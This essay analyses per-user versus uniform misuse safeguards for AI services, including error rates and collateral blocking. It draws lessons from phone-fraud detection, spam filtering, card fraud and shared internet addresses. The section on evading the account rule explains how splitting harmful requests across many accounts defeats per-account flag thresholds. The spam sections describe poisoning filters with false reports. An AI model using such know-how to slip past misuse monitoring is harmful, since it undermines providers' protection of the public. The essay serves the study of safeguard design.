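# Per-user and uniform safeguards in AI services, and who bears their errors

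## What a safeguard can be tied to, and how errors build up

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to AI models, and some customers use the models for fraud, hacking or surveillance. The companies try to prevent this with rules about what a model will help with and automated checks on what people ask and what the model answers. When a company finds that someone has misused a model despite these safeguards, it can restrict that person's account or tighten the rules for everyone.

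A company often does both. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who used Anthropic's model Claude to build a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account and added new detections against future misuse. The ban affected one person, but if the new detections run on all traffic, their mistakes will affect customers who have nothing to do with Mali. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the team routinely bans the accounts involved, then uses what it learned to improve safeguards across the product.

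A *uniform policy* is a safeguard that treats the same request the same way whoever sends it. *Per-user adaptation* means changing the safeguards for one user, account or source because of what it did or who the provider thinks it is. *Global adaptation* means changing the safeguards for all users after the provider has found misuse, so that a new uniform policy replaces the old one. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that combines all three. Every request passes through a *classifier*, an automated system that labels a request, reply or account as acceptable or suspicious. If one user keeps sending suspicious requests, the developer suspends the account, then warns the user, then bans the account. The developer also collects newly found ways around the safeguards and retrains the classifiers on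 them every 24 hours, for all users.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) defines the per-user approach as keeping a record of one user's past queries and, if the evidence adds up to misuse, blocking that user while leaving benign users unaffected. The approach is attractive because it would spare benign users, but whether it does depends on how often the classifier is wrong and what the provider ties the block to.

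### Units of enforcement

The *unit of enforcement* is what a block applies to. The narrowest unit is a single request, where the provider sees one piece of text and little else. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing a page or running a click farm that cheats advertisers, and the request looks the same either way. A *false positive* is a harmless request or innocent user that a safeguard treats as harmful. At this level it does little harm, because the user loses only one answer, or gets a weaker one if the provider uses a *fallback*, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

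Small error rates add up even within one session, which is a string of requests. If errors are independent, a check that errs on 1% of steps has a 63% chance of erring at least once in a session of 100 steps. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tests classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it works. It sets their *thresholds*, the scores at which a safeguard acts, by the error rate per session, because a single false flag can interrupt an otherwise harmless session.

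When a safeguard is tied to an account, the provider can look at the account's history. Microsoft scores its customers' patterns of use partly by how often and how severely its classifiers flag their content. Sumers and colleagues use a language model to summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, usually for one user at a time, which can reveal a click farm. A human reviews the result before Anthropic acts on it. But a mistaken block on an account stops everything the person used the service for, including the kinds of requests that no classifier ever flagged.

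An organisation's account may cover a whole workforce, or all the customers of an app that runs on the model. Sometimes the organisation is plainly the right target, as when Anthropic banned 16 accounts and their associated organisations after linking them to Iranian security agencies. In other cases, blocking the organisation would also block innocent users, and OpenAI asks developers to send a stable identifier for each end user so that it can block only the person responsible. *Collateral blocking* means blocking innocent users because they share an account, organisation or address with someone under suspicion.

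Internet addresses are even worse in this respect, because the people who share one may have nothing in common. Giotsas and Fayed write in *One IP address, many users*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, that a single address may represent hundreds or even thousands of users. Mobile carriers and other internet providers put many subscribers behind one address because addresses are scarce. Virtual private networks (VPNs) have a similar effect because they route customers' traffic through shared exits. Anthropic observed the same commercial VPN exit in two of its surveillance cases. This is a useful clue for an investigator but a poor basis for a block, because other customers may use the same exit.

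Finally, a provider can tie its safeguards to a verified person. *Identity verification* means checking that an account belongs to a real, named person or organisation, usually with official documents. Clymer and colleagues include it so that a banned user will struggle to open a new account, but an innocent person banned by mistake will struggle to open one too. Every user also has to hand over documents, including the great majority whom the provider will never suspect.

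### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Each innocent account sends 100 requests a week, and the classifier wrongly flags each request with probability 1%. Each malicious account sends 20 harmful requests a week, and the classifier flags each one with probability 50%. The service blocks any account that collects five flags in a week, and the count resets to zero every week.

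If the classifier's errors are independent of one another, the number of flags on an account follows the binomial distribution. With n requests and a flag probability of p, the chance of exactly k flags is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. For an innocent account, the chances of zero, one, two, three and four flags are 36.6%, 37.0%, 18.5%, 6.1% and 1.5%. That leaves about 0.34% for five or more, so the service blocks some 3,430 of its 999,000 innocent accounts. For a malicious account the chance of five or more flags is about 99.4%, so it blocks about 994 of the 1,000. Roughly three quarters of the blocked accounts are innocent.

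The *base-rate problem* is that when a test looks for something rare, even a small error rate among the many innocent cases can produce false alarms that outnumber the correct detections. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. The share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. If a detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, that share drops to about 58%. If it instead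 catches every intrusion but raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%.

How bad the problem is for AI services depends on the share of requests that are harmful, which outsiders mostly have to guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of systems that predict misbehaviour by language models, puts malicious queries at roughly 8% of all queries in real deployments. At that rate, about 81% of the invented classifier's flags would be correct, compared with only 1% in the example, where about one in 5,000 requests is harmful. A company that looks only for the most serious kinds of misuse presumably faces a rate closer to one in 5,000 than to 8%.

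Against that background, the account threshold does quite well. Although 99% of flags are wrong, only 78% of blocks are, because five flags in a week are much better evidence than one. Blocking at the first flag would remove 63% of innocent accounts in the first week. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, which predates today's AI services, proposes waiting before acting on a signal, on the grounds that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

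A uniform policy would refuse flagged requests but never block accounts. Innocent users would lose about one request a week each on average, or 999,000 in total, and none would lose an account. The 3,430 users wrongly blocked under account blocking would have sent 343,000 requests a week, so account blocking stops more harmless requests overall if a wrongful block lasts longer than about three weeks. It also concentrates the whole loss on a few people. However, the uniform policy lets through ten harmful requests a week from every malicious account indefinitely. Account blocking without refusals also lets through about ten before the fifth flag, but none after the account is blocked.

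In the second week only about six malicious accounts remain, but the service blocks another 3,400 innocent ones. If no new malicious users arrive and nobody gets an account back, it will have blocked about 16% of innocent accounts within a year.

If errors were independent, raising the threshold from five flags to eight would cut the number of innocent accounts blocked in the first week to about eight, and the service would still catch 87% of the malicious ones. But errors are almost certainly not independent, since a classifier that misreads one of a virologist's questions will probably misread the next. Suppose the same 1% average came from a tenth of innocent users who each faced a 10% flag rate, while the others were never flagged. A threshold of five would then block nearly 10% of all innocent accounts in a week, and a threshold of eight would still block about 8%. The figure of 0.34%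 is therefore too low, perhaps far too low.

### Three variations

The result depends heavily on who sends the requests and on what the service counts flags against. The threshold is five throughout the table.

| What the service counts flags on | Requests a week | Flag rate per request | Chance of five or more flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| An innocent account | 100 | 1% | 0.34% |
| An innocent account in a group with more false flags | 100 | 3% | 18% |
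| An innocent heavy user | 300 | 1% | 18% |
| An organisation of five innocent users | 500 | 1% | 56% |
| An address with 200 innocent users behind it | 20,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| A malicious account | 20 | 50% | 99.4% |
| One of ten accounts that split those 20 harmful requests | 2 | 50% | 0% |

Members of the group with more false flags face three times the usual error rate on each request, but the service blocks them about fifty times as often. While flags are rare, the chance of collecting five of them grows with roughly the fifth power of the flag rate, so tripling the rate could in principle multiply the blocks by 243. At 3%, flags are no longer rare, which limits the increase to a factor of about 53. Doubling the rate to 2% makes a block fifteen times as likely. Raising the threshold to eight flags makes blocks rarer for both groups, but the ratio between their block rates grows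 to about 1,300.

A threefold gap is realistic for some filters. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) tested prompt filters for image generators, using a language model to rewrite the same prompts in five English dialects. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 15.58% of harmless prompts in standard American English, 32.37% in African American English and 43.75% in Chicano English. Indian English made no real difference, and Jamaican English drew fewer false flags than the standard version. OpenAI's moderation filter hardly ever flagged harmless standard prompts, and its weakness was missing harmful ones in dialect, so nobody can assume the direction of the gap in advance. Kim and colleagues traced the gap to training data dominated by standard English. Retraining on a balanced mix removed it from the open-source filter, and a provider could make that kind of repair once for all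 users.

*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) gives a reason to treat such figures with some care. One language model it tested wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people as hateful, compared with at most 3.6% for other groups. When the researchers held the wording constant, the excess fell to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the model's 13 false positives on statements about Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, and the test included such items only for certain groups. This suggests the model is less prejudiced about identity itself than the first figures imply. But people who use reclaimed slurs could still be wrongly flagged, and an account rule would count those flags like any others.

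Tying the safeguard to a shared address fails for a simpler reason. Two hundred innocent users send 20,000 requests a week and collect about 200 flags. If their traffic is steady, they pass the threshold of five in a little over four hours. The service could set a much higher threshold for addresses, say 250 flags. But the weekly count for such an address varies by chance by about 14 flags either way, and one malicious user adds only about ten, so a threshold high enough to spare the innocent users would almost always miss that person.

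An attacker can evade the account rule by spreading requests over several accounts. If someone sends 20 harmful requests from ten accounts, two from each, no account can reach five flags. Five accounts with four requests each would also work. This is a *Sybil attack*, in which one actor poses as many by controlling many accounts, and it works better when new accounts are cheap. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may rotate accounts to escape a defence built on one user's history. If every malicious user did this, the rule in the example would catch none of them and still block 3,430 innocent accounts a week. A policy of refusing flagged requests would remain just as effective, because each harmful request has the same 50% chance of refusal whichever account sends it.

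### Fairness and the chance to object

One natural demand is that innocent people in different groups face the same risk of a wrongful block. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) formalizes this as *equalized odds*, which requires that innocent people be flagged at the same rate in every group, and that guilty people also be flagged at the same rate in every group. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) gives an example that fails this test, in which two groups have false-positive rates of 0.2 and 0.4 and true-positive rates (the share of real cases the system finds) of 0.7 and 0.4. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) explains a weaker version, equal opportunity, which requires equality only in the beneficial outcome. For a loan, that means equal approval rates among people who would repay. For a safeguard, the beneficial outcome is being left alone, so the nearest equivalent is an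 equal false-positive rate among innocent users in each group.

The heavy user in the table faces the same 1% error rate on each request as everyone else, but the service blocks that user's account about fifty times as often. An audit of single requests would miss this difference, so audits have to count errors at the unit of enforcement, which here is the account. Even then, an audit may not satisfy everyone, because measures of fairness can conflict.

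A rule can also burden one group more than others without naming any group, which is called *disparate impact*. Blocking by internet address is an example. Giotsas and Fayed explain that organisations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations of addresses decades ago, so networks that grew later, including those in much of Africa and South Asia, have to put more users behind each address. A blocking rule applied identically to every address will therefore block more innocent people in those regions.

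What a person can do after a mistake depends partly on what the safeguard is tied to. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) page lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 overturned bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. The overturned bans don't measure the total number of mistakes, because although many of the people who did not appeal were no doubt banned correctly, others may have given up or not known that they could appeal. Someone whose harmless request OpenAI keeps blocking can contact its support staff, but OpenAI says that it cannot currently unblock an individual end user's identifier. Subscribers whose carrier puts them behind a shared address usually do not know that they share one, so if they are blocked, they have little means of finding out why or whom to ask.

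## Spam and phone fraud: a filter for each user or one filter for all

Phone companies and email providers had to choose between per-user and uniform safeguards long before AI services did, and researchers at two of these companies published direct comparisons. The first study was about mobile phone fraud. In the 1990s, a mobile phone broadcast two unencrypted numbers that together identified the customer's account. A thief with fairly cheap equipment could pick up these numbers and program them into another phone, and the network would bill the thief's calls to the customer. The industry called this *cloning*. Customers typically noticed the charges on their next bill and disputed them, and the phone company wrote them off.

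### Fraud rules fitted to each customer

Fawcett and Provost's *Adaptive Fraud Detection* (1997) describes DC-1, a detector they built at the phone company NYNEX. They had first tried to classify single calls as fraudulent or legitimate, but any classifier that caught a useful share of the cloned accounts also raised far too many false alarms. One reason was that a call from Brooklyn is ordinary for a customer who lives there but odd for one who lives in Boston. Another was that one person's calls vary a lot, so a single unusual call is weak evidence of fraud. DC-1 therefore compares a whole day of calls on an account with the same account's past.

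A rule-learning program searched accounts that thieves had cloned for conditions that separated the thief's calls from the customer's. On one account, for example, a call made at night from the Bronx had an 89% chance of being fraudulent. The program worked on one account at a time because pooling the calls can hide the evidence. If half the customers lived in New York and half in Los Angeles, and thieves always used the stolen numbers in the other city, each city would produce half of the honest calls and half of the fraudulent ones. A call's origin would then look useless in the pooled data, though it would be nearly decisive on any single account.

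Most of these rules were peculiar to one account. Fawcett and Provost kept 3,630 that applied to at least two, and found that 99 of those were enough to cover the accounts. They then turned each rule into *monitors*, which measure how far a customer's behaviour departs from normal. A monitor first records 30 days of calls that are known to be free of fraud. One type stores the highest daily number of calls that match the rule, and reports whether a new day exceeds it. The other type stores the average daily minutes of matching calls, μ, and their standard deviation, σ, which measures how much the minutes vary from day to day. It scores a new day with a minutes of such calls as

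score = (a − μ) / σ if a is greater than μ, and 0 otherwise.

A customer who averages five minutes of calls a night from the Bronx, with a standard deviation of two minutes, gets a score of 5 on a night with 15 minutes. A customer who averages 20 minutes of such calls a night gets a score of 0 for the same 15 minutes.

Finally, DC-1 multiplies the output of each of the eleven selected monitors by a learned weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. Fawcett and Provost chose the threshold that cost the company least, counting $5 of an analyst's time for each false alarm and 40 cents for each minute of undetected fraud.

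The data covered four months of calls in the New York area. The rules came from 879 accounts with more than 500,000 calls, and the days used for training and testing came from about 3,600 accounts. Each test used 5,000 account-days, 20% of which contained fraud. The table gives averages over ten runs for two threshold settings, one chosen for the best accuracy and the other for the lowest cost.

| Detector | Basis of comparison | Best accuracy | Lowest cost |
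|---|---|---|---|
| No alarms at all | None | 80% | $18,111 |
| Overlapping calls and impossibly fast journeys | The same test for every account | 82% | $17,578 |
| Rules learned from pooled calls (better of two versions) | The customer's own past | 88% | $8,611 |
| Total minutes of use | The customer's own past | 88% | $6,938 |
| Thirteen hand-built methods combined | A mixture | 90% | $6,557 |
| DC-1 | The customer's own past | 92% | $5,403 |

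The detector that applied the same test to every account looked for overlapping calls, or for two calls too far apart for one person to have made both. Its alarms were accurate, so it rarely troubled innocent customers, but many cloned accounts never produced such calls. Comparing total minutes with the customer's own past cut the cost by about 60%, even though it ignored where and when the calls took place. DC-1's more specific rules reduced the cost by a further 22%, so most of the benefit came from having a personal baseline at all.

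The pooled rules don't test a uniform policy as directly as they seem to, because Fawcett and Provost also gave the detectors using those rules a personal baseline. The comparison therefore isolates the effect of where the rules were learned, and learning them within accounts cut the cost by more than a third. A purely uniform classifier of single calls would presumably have done worse than anything in the lower half of the table.

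The flat cost of $5 per false alarm also ignores which customers are affected. Fawcett and Provost point out that a detector based on total use makes its mistakes on the heaviest users, who are the company's best customers. Fraud on 20% of account-days is also presumably far more than a phone company normally sees, so in practice the base-rate problem would make a larger share of alarms false. Fawcett and Provost varied the share of fraudulent days between 1% and 25%, and found that a detector with a threshold retuned to each level cost less than one with a fixed threshold. Retuning the threshold is a global adjustment, and it works well in combination with personal profiles.

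### Newcomers and people who change their habits

DC-1 can't assess a customer who joined last week. The study included only accounts with at least 30 days of use before any fraud, so its results do not cover new customers. A company could apply the same rules to all new customers until it has enough history on each, but they would then get weaker protection and perhaps more false alarms.

Honest customers whose lives change are a harder problem. The best single monitor in DC-1 reacted to evening calls by people who did not normally make them. This pattern is a good sign of cloning, but it also fits someone who has just started a night job. Travel creates the same difficulty. Fawcett and Provost mention an earlier suggestion that detectors should recognise separate "at home" and "travel" patterns for each person, but they knew of nobody who had tried it.

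The formula is also stricter with people of regular habits. Ten minutes above average gives a score of 10 if the customer's standard deviation is one minute, but only 2 if it is five minutes. This is reasonable because a change in a very regular person's behaviour is better evidence of a thief. But two honest people who make the same unusual calls can face quite different risks of a false alarm.

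### Shared and personal weights in a spam filter

Email providers also have to deal with users who disagree about what spam is, such as whether a particular newsletter is junk. A separate filter for every user would respect these differences, but most people label few emails or none. Weinberger, Dasgupta and colleagues (2009), in *Feature Hashing for Large Scale Multitask Learning*, note that a purely personal filter can't do better than random guessing for a user who has never labelled anything. Their solution, developed at Yahoo, was to train a common filter and the personal filters together.

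The filter represents an email as a list of word counts, x. It has a list of shared weights, w₀, with one number for each word, and a similar list w_u for each user u. The score is

score = (w₀ + w_u) · x

which means that the filter adds the shared and personal weights for each word, multiplies by the number of times the word appears, and sums over all words. A high score means spam. Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues (2009), in *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick*, imagine a user called Barney who likes emails containing the word "viagra", unlike most people. To put invented numbers on it, the shared weight might be +3 and Barney's own weight −4. The word would then lower the score of an email to Barney by 1, and raise the score of the same email by 3 for someone who has never labelled anything. Newcomers simply get the common filter, which solves the problem that DC-1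 had with them.

Yahoo's data had 433,167 users and 40 million distinct words, so a separate weight for each word and user would have meant storing about 17 trillion weights, too many to fit in memory. Weinberger and colleagues avoided this with a *hash function*, which turns any string of text into a bucket number, always the same one for the same string. When an email arrives for Barney, the system hashes each word twice, once alone and once with Barney's user ID attached. Words that fall into the same bucket share one weight, even if they come from different users' emails. With 22-bit bucket numbers, the system stores about 4.2 million weights.

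Different strings will often land in the same bucket. To limit the damage, a second hash function gives each string a plus or minus sign, so that the errors cancel out on average. Training also happens after hashing, so a bucket with contradictory contents tends to end up with a small weight. The score that the system actually computes is

hashed score = (w₀ + w_u) · x + ε_d + ε_i

where ε_d is the distortion from collisions among the words within the shared filter or within the user's own filter, and ε_i is the interference between different filters, including those of other users. Weinberger and colleagues proved that large interference is very unlikely when there are enough buckets. Its typical size shrinks with the square root of their number, so four times as many buckets roughly halve it.

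They tested the method on 3.2 million emails collected over 14 days, using the first ten days for training and the last four for testing. They set the threshold so that each filter wrongly classified 1% of legitimate email as spam. The combined filter let through about 30% less spam on average than a common filter alone. The reduction was up to 65% for users who had labelled the most emails and almost 20% for those who had labelled none. Users who had labelled only one email did no better than those who had labelled none.

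Weinberger and colleagues explain that people with no personal weights gained because active users' personal weights absorb their peculiar opinions, which leaves the shared weights closer to what everyone agrees is spam. However, Attenberg and colleagues found that this depends on having enough memory. With too few buckets, collisions filled the common filter with other people's preferences, so active users benefited at the expense of those who labelled little.

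These results are impressive, but they cover only one kind of error. The 1% limit applied to legitimate email across all users, so one user could have lost 5% of their real mail while many others lost almost none. Neither paper reports how the wrongly blocked emails were spread across users. Yahoo's data-sharing agreement also barred publication of the absolute error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether 30% less spam meant several fewer spam emails a day or one fewer a month.

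### False votes and shared failures

Gmail also combined the two kinds of filter. Google (2007) told users that their own spam reports built a personal filter that could override the system-wide one. When many people reported the same email, Gmail began to block similar emails for everyone.

This gives spammers a reason to submit false reports. Bursztein (2018) reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends limiting how much any small group of users or addresses can contribute to the training data. A provider should also compare each new filter with the previous one on the same traffic, and test it on a fixed collection of known attacks and normal emails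 before release. The limit on contributions only works if accounts are hard to get, but Bursztein notes that the industry's use of such limits has helped create a busy black market in accounts and internet addresses.

Personal weights might offer some protection. Attenberg and colleagues took a public collection of 75,419 emails and gave random labels to the emails of 0%, 20% or 40% of users. With enough buckets, the combined filter did clearly better than the common one. They argue that random labels are a harder test than consistent lies, since a personal filter could learn that a particular user always lies and reverse the labels. But that would only correct the filter for the liar's own inbox, and a spammer wants to reach other people's. An organised campaign also pushes the shared weights towards accepting particular messages, which random labels don't do. The experiment is therefore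 fairly weak evidence about the kind of attack Gmail faced.

Attackers can also use false votes against innocent people, for instance by reporting a competitor's content as abusive. Bursztein advises providers never to penalize anyone based on user reports until they have checked that the reports are authentic and combined them with other evidence. The advice applies equally to per-user safeguards, because a malicious complaint could get one person's account blocked as easily as it could distort a common filter.

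A common filter can also fail without any attacker. Taylor (2009), in *This morning's spam filter issue*, describes a fault in Google's malware filters that sent legitimate emails to users' spam folders for two hours. Google promised to move them back within about a day. More recently, O'Brien, in *Gmail's spam filter and automatic sorting are broken*, reported for The Verge that promotional emails had started to flood users' main inboxes. Failures like these affect many people at once, so the provider hears about them quickly, whereas someone whose personal filter has gone wrong may never see the missing emails.

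According to *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022), Gmail combined users' feedback with signals about the sender, such as the domain and internet address, and Google planned to let users personalise their filtering further.

### Wrongly declined card payments

A study of bank fraud offers a cleaner comparison than the phone study. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) trained two versions of the same type of classifier on data from the Spanish bank BBVA. One used only the details of the current transaction, such as the amount and the type of merchant. The other also used summaries of the card's past, such as its average purchase and the number of countries where the customer had used it. The target for both was to catch at least 89% of fraud. On 1.85 million test transactions, the version without history wrongly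 flagged 162,302 and the version with history 53,592, which lowered the false-positive rate from 8.9% to 2.96%. The two versions missed almost the same number of frauds. Summaries up to 35 days old preserved most of the gain.

Every card in the test had been used fraudulently at some point, which makes the results look better than they would be in normal use. In the bank's full data, customers reported roughly one in 7,400 card transactions as fraudulent. If the same error rates held there, even the better classifier would flag about 240 honest transactions for each fraud it caught. That is a reason to message the customer to confirm the purchase rather than block the card.

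The study also shows how errors fall on the bank and its customers. The classifier with history had far fewer false positives than BBVA's existing system, but it would have cost the bank more because it missed some large frauds. Wedge and colleagues therefore gave more weight to expensive transactions. This cut the bank's estimated losses from €678,000 to €255,000, but it did so by stopping more honest purchases. The number of wrongly flagged transactions rose from 53,592 to 133,254, which was still less than half as many as under the existing system.

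Their cost formula explains why. They assume that half of wrongly declined purchases go through on a second attempt, and that the bank loses a 1.75% fee on the rest. Wrongly declining a €100 purchase therefore costs the bank about 88 cents on average, while missing a €100 fraud costs it €100. A bank that considered nothing else would accept up to 114 wrongful declines to stop one fraud of the same size. The formula leaves out the merchant's lost sale, the customer's embarrassment at the till, and the business the bank loses when customers go elsewhere. That lost business gives banks a commercial reason to avoid wrongful declines. ABA Banking Journal (2020) reports that monthly spending on a card falls by an average of 15% over the six months after a second or later wrongful decline.

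It is hard to say how common wrongful declines are today, because the available figures come mostly from surveys and from companies that sell fraud prevention. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026), 65% of merchants estimated that they wrongly rejected between 2% and 10% of online orders, with most estimates towards the lower end. The share reporting less than 2% had fallen since the previous year. These estimates do not cover purchases that only the bank refused. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), by Datos Insights, a consultancy that sells advice on avoiding wrongful declines, puts their worldwide cost at $213 billion in 2025.

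Older figures have similar problems. Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* covers a 2015 estimate that 15% of US cardholders had a payment wrongly declined in a year, and that merchants lost $118 billion in sales as a result, compared with $9 billion in fraud. But a merchant that loses a sale keeps the goods, so the two amounts are not really comparable. Marchini's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* (2018) gives a much lower figure for 2017, 6.7% of consumers. The merchants' estimates are probably the best guide to how often online orders are wrongly declined, and the dollar totals deserve little weight.

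FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders* reports that the top 20% of accounts by spending accounted for about 75% of wrongly declined purchases by value. Those accounts also made up 70% of all spending, so their share of the value wrongly declined was only slightly more than proportional.

Card companies are making more use of each customer's history. Datos Insights recommends that banks replace a single threshold with decisions about individual cardholders. TechNode Global reports that Visa is introducing a model trained on billions of transactions, and Visa says such models analyse a customer's entire transaction history. TechInformed reports that Mastercard is also training a large model on transaction data. Mastercard said in 2024 that an earlier product had reduced false positives by more than 85% in its own analysis. The design resembles the Yahoo filter in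 that the company learns from all its customers and then judges each payment against one customer's history.

### Why AI misuse is different

Fawcett and Provost call cloning a case of *superimposition fraud*, because the thief uses an account that an honest customer is also using. Card theft works the same way. Fawcett and Provost contrast this kind of fraud with predicting which phone customers will fail to pay their bills, where the company does not need to separate an honest user from an intruder. Most AI misuse is closer to the unpaid bills. Someone who opens an account to run scams has no honest history to compare against, and a provider that used the first month as a baseline would record the scams as normal. A more patient attacker could send harmless requests for a month and then gradually shift to harmful ones.

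A cardholder also wants the bank to stop the fraud. ABA Banking Journal suggests that banks ask customers which transactions are genuine. Their answers are useful because a customer has little reason to approve a thief's purchase. If an AI provider asks suspected users whether their requests were legitimate, honest and malicious users will both say yes.

For similar reasons, AI providers have fewer labelled examples to learn from. NYNEX knew which calls were fraudulent because customers disputed them, and Yahoo knew which emails were spam because recipients labelled them. These labels had errors, and NYNEX often gave customers the benefit of the doubt about when the fraud had begun. But the victim of an AI-assisted scam is usually someone outside the service who never sees the scammer's requests. The provider has to rely much more on its own classifiers and investigators, so it may not find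 out when they are wrong.

An AI provider also cannot simply give users the filter they vote for. If Barney's spam filter becomes more lenient, the extra spam goes mostly to him, but if an AI user could loosen the safeguards by marking every refusal as a mistake, the harm could fall on other people.

The analogy does hold when someone steals an account. Bursztein describes how attackers in 2017 mined cryptocurrency by hijacking customers' Google Cloud accounts, among other methods. Mining changed the accounts' computing use so much that Google could detect it and warn the customers. An AI provider could do the same when an account suddenly behaves unlike its owner, and the owner would probably welcome the warning. But when the provider suspects the owner, an innocent owner can't resolve the problem by confirming a purchase or using another card, and has to convince a company that has good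 reason to doubt the answer.

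## Shared internet addresses: mobile carriers, Wikipedia and university campuses

A bank or an email provider knows whose account is being used, but many websites let people read, search or post without an account, so the operator may know little about a visitor except the internet address the request came from. Treating each address as one person was once reasonable, but so many people now share addresses that it is often wrong.

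### How a carrier puts many customers behind one address

IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that hand them out had almost none left by the early 2010s. IPv6, the newer system, allows vastly more, but adoption has been slow. Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) put IPv4's share of human web traffic at 76%. Providers with more customers than addresses turned to *carrier-grade network address translation* (CGNAT).

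CGNAT repeats the address replacement that home routers already do. A laptop at home has a private address that works only inside the house. When the laptop opens a website, the router replaces that address with the one the provider gave the household. Without CGNAT, the household's address is public, and the website's operator sees it. With CGNAT, the household's address is also private, and equipment in the provider's network replaces it with a public address that other customers are using at the same time. The equipment also gives the connection a port number and records which customer the port belongs to. When the website replies to that address and port, the equipment uses the record to send the reply to the right household.

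The website's operator can see the port number, but only the provider can link it to a customer. In Miller's *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting* (2025), a post to a mailing list for network operators, a provider describes pools in which 32 to 256 customers share each address. The customers sharing an address all live in the same subdivision.

CGNAT is most common where the early allocations left addresses scarce. In *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues found the largest numbers of CGNAT addresses in Brazil, India and the United States, but the highest proportions in Africa and in Central and South-East Asia. African providers also seem to put more people behind each address, judging by the variety of browsers in the traffic. Mobile networks rely heavily on CGNAT, and many people in poorer countries can connect only through them. Scarcity does not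 explain every case, because many networks with more addresses than users have also adopted CGNAT.

### Rate limits on shared addresses

Websites that use Cloudflare's network can set *rate limits*, which slow or block an address that sends too many requests in a given time. In October 2025, Giotsas and Fayed published a study of whether such measures affect people behind CGNAT more than other users. Nothing in a web request shows that it came through CGNAT, so they first had to collect examples.

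The researchers used more than 9,000 small measuring devices in homes and offices around the world, and traced the route from each device to its own public address. If the route passed through a range of addresses reserved for providers' internal use, the device was probably behind CGNAT. They also searched public network records for words such as "cgnat", and subscribed to VPN services to learn which addresses those used. This gave them 215,770 CGNAT addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses (a *proxy* is a computer that relays other people's traffic) and 878,560 addresses without large-scale sharing.

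They trained a classifier on 70% of these addresses and tested it on the rest, keeping neighbouring addresses in the same set so that it could not succeed just by recognising a network from its training data. The most useful evidence was variety in the traffic, because a thousand households use many kinds of browser and visit unrelated websites, while a single busy bot does not. The classifier labelled 98% of the test addresses correctly, and 96% in a separate check with data from a mobile provider and a set of proxies.

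Giotsas and Fayed then applied it to live traffic. Cloudflare's bot detection labelled an average of 7% of the requests from a CGNAT address as automated, compared with 13.1% for other addresses. The medians were almost identical, at 4.8% and 4.7%, so the gap in averages came mainly from a minority of unshared addresses that sent almost nothing but bot traffic. Even so, Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses.

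The likely reason is that a CGNAT address sends about 16 times as many requests as an unshared one. If busy and quiet addresses had similar bot rates, a typical CGNAT address would send eight or nine times as many automated requests as an unshared one, and 17 times as many human ones. A website owner who only counted suspicious requests per address would therefore think the CGNAT address was much worse, even though a larger share of its traffic came from humans.

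Cloudflare's bot detection did not show the bias. It scores each request on many features, and Cloudflare had announced in 2021 that information about shared addresses would be one of them. But this finding is weaker than the one about rate limits, because Cloudflare was checking the detector against its own scores. If the detector tended to miss bots behind CGNAT, the comparison would understate the bot traffic from those addresses. The study also doesn't report how many people the rate limits affected, or for how long.

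### Blocklists and reused addresses

Many operators also use *blocklists*, which are ready-made lists of addresses seen sending spam or attacking other computers. A listing can affect innocent people who share the address, or who receive it later, because many providers regularly reassign addresses among their customers. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) looked for both problems in 151 public blocklists over 83 days in 2019 and 2020.

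The researchers looked for shared addresses by contacting users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If two copies of the program with different identifiers answered from different ports on the same address, at least two people were probably using that address. About 29,700 of the blocklisted addresses passed this test, and 60% of the blocklists contained at least one. The researchers found as many as 78 users behind a single address, but only two behind 68.5% of the shared addresses and fewer than ten behind almost 98%. The study could detect only people who were running BitTorrent, so the real numbers must be higher, probably far higher for mobile carriers.

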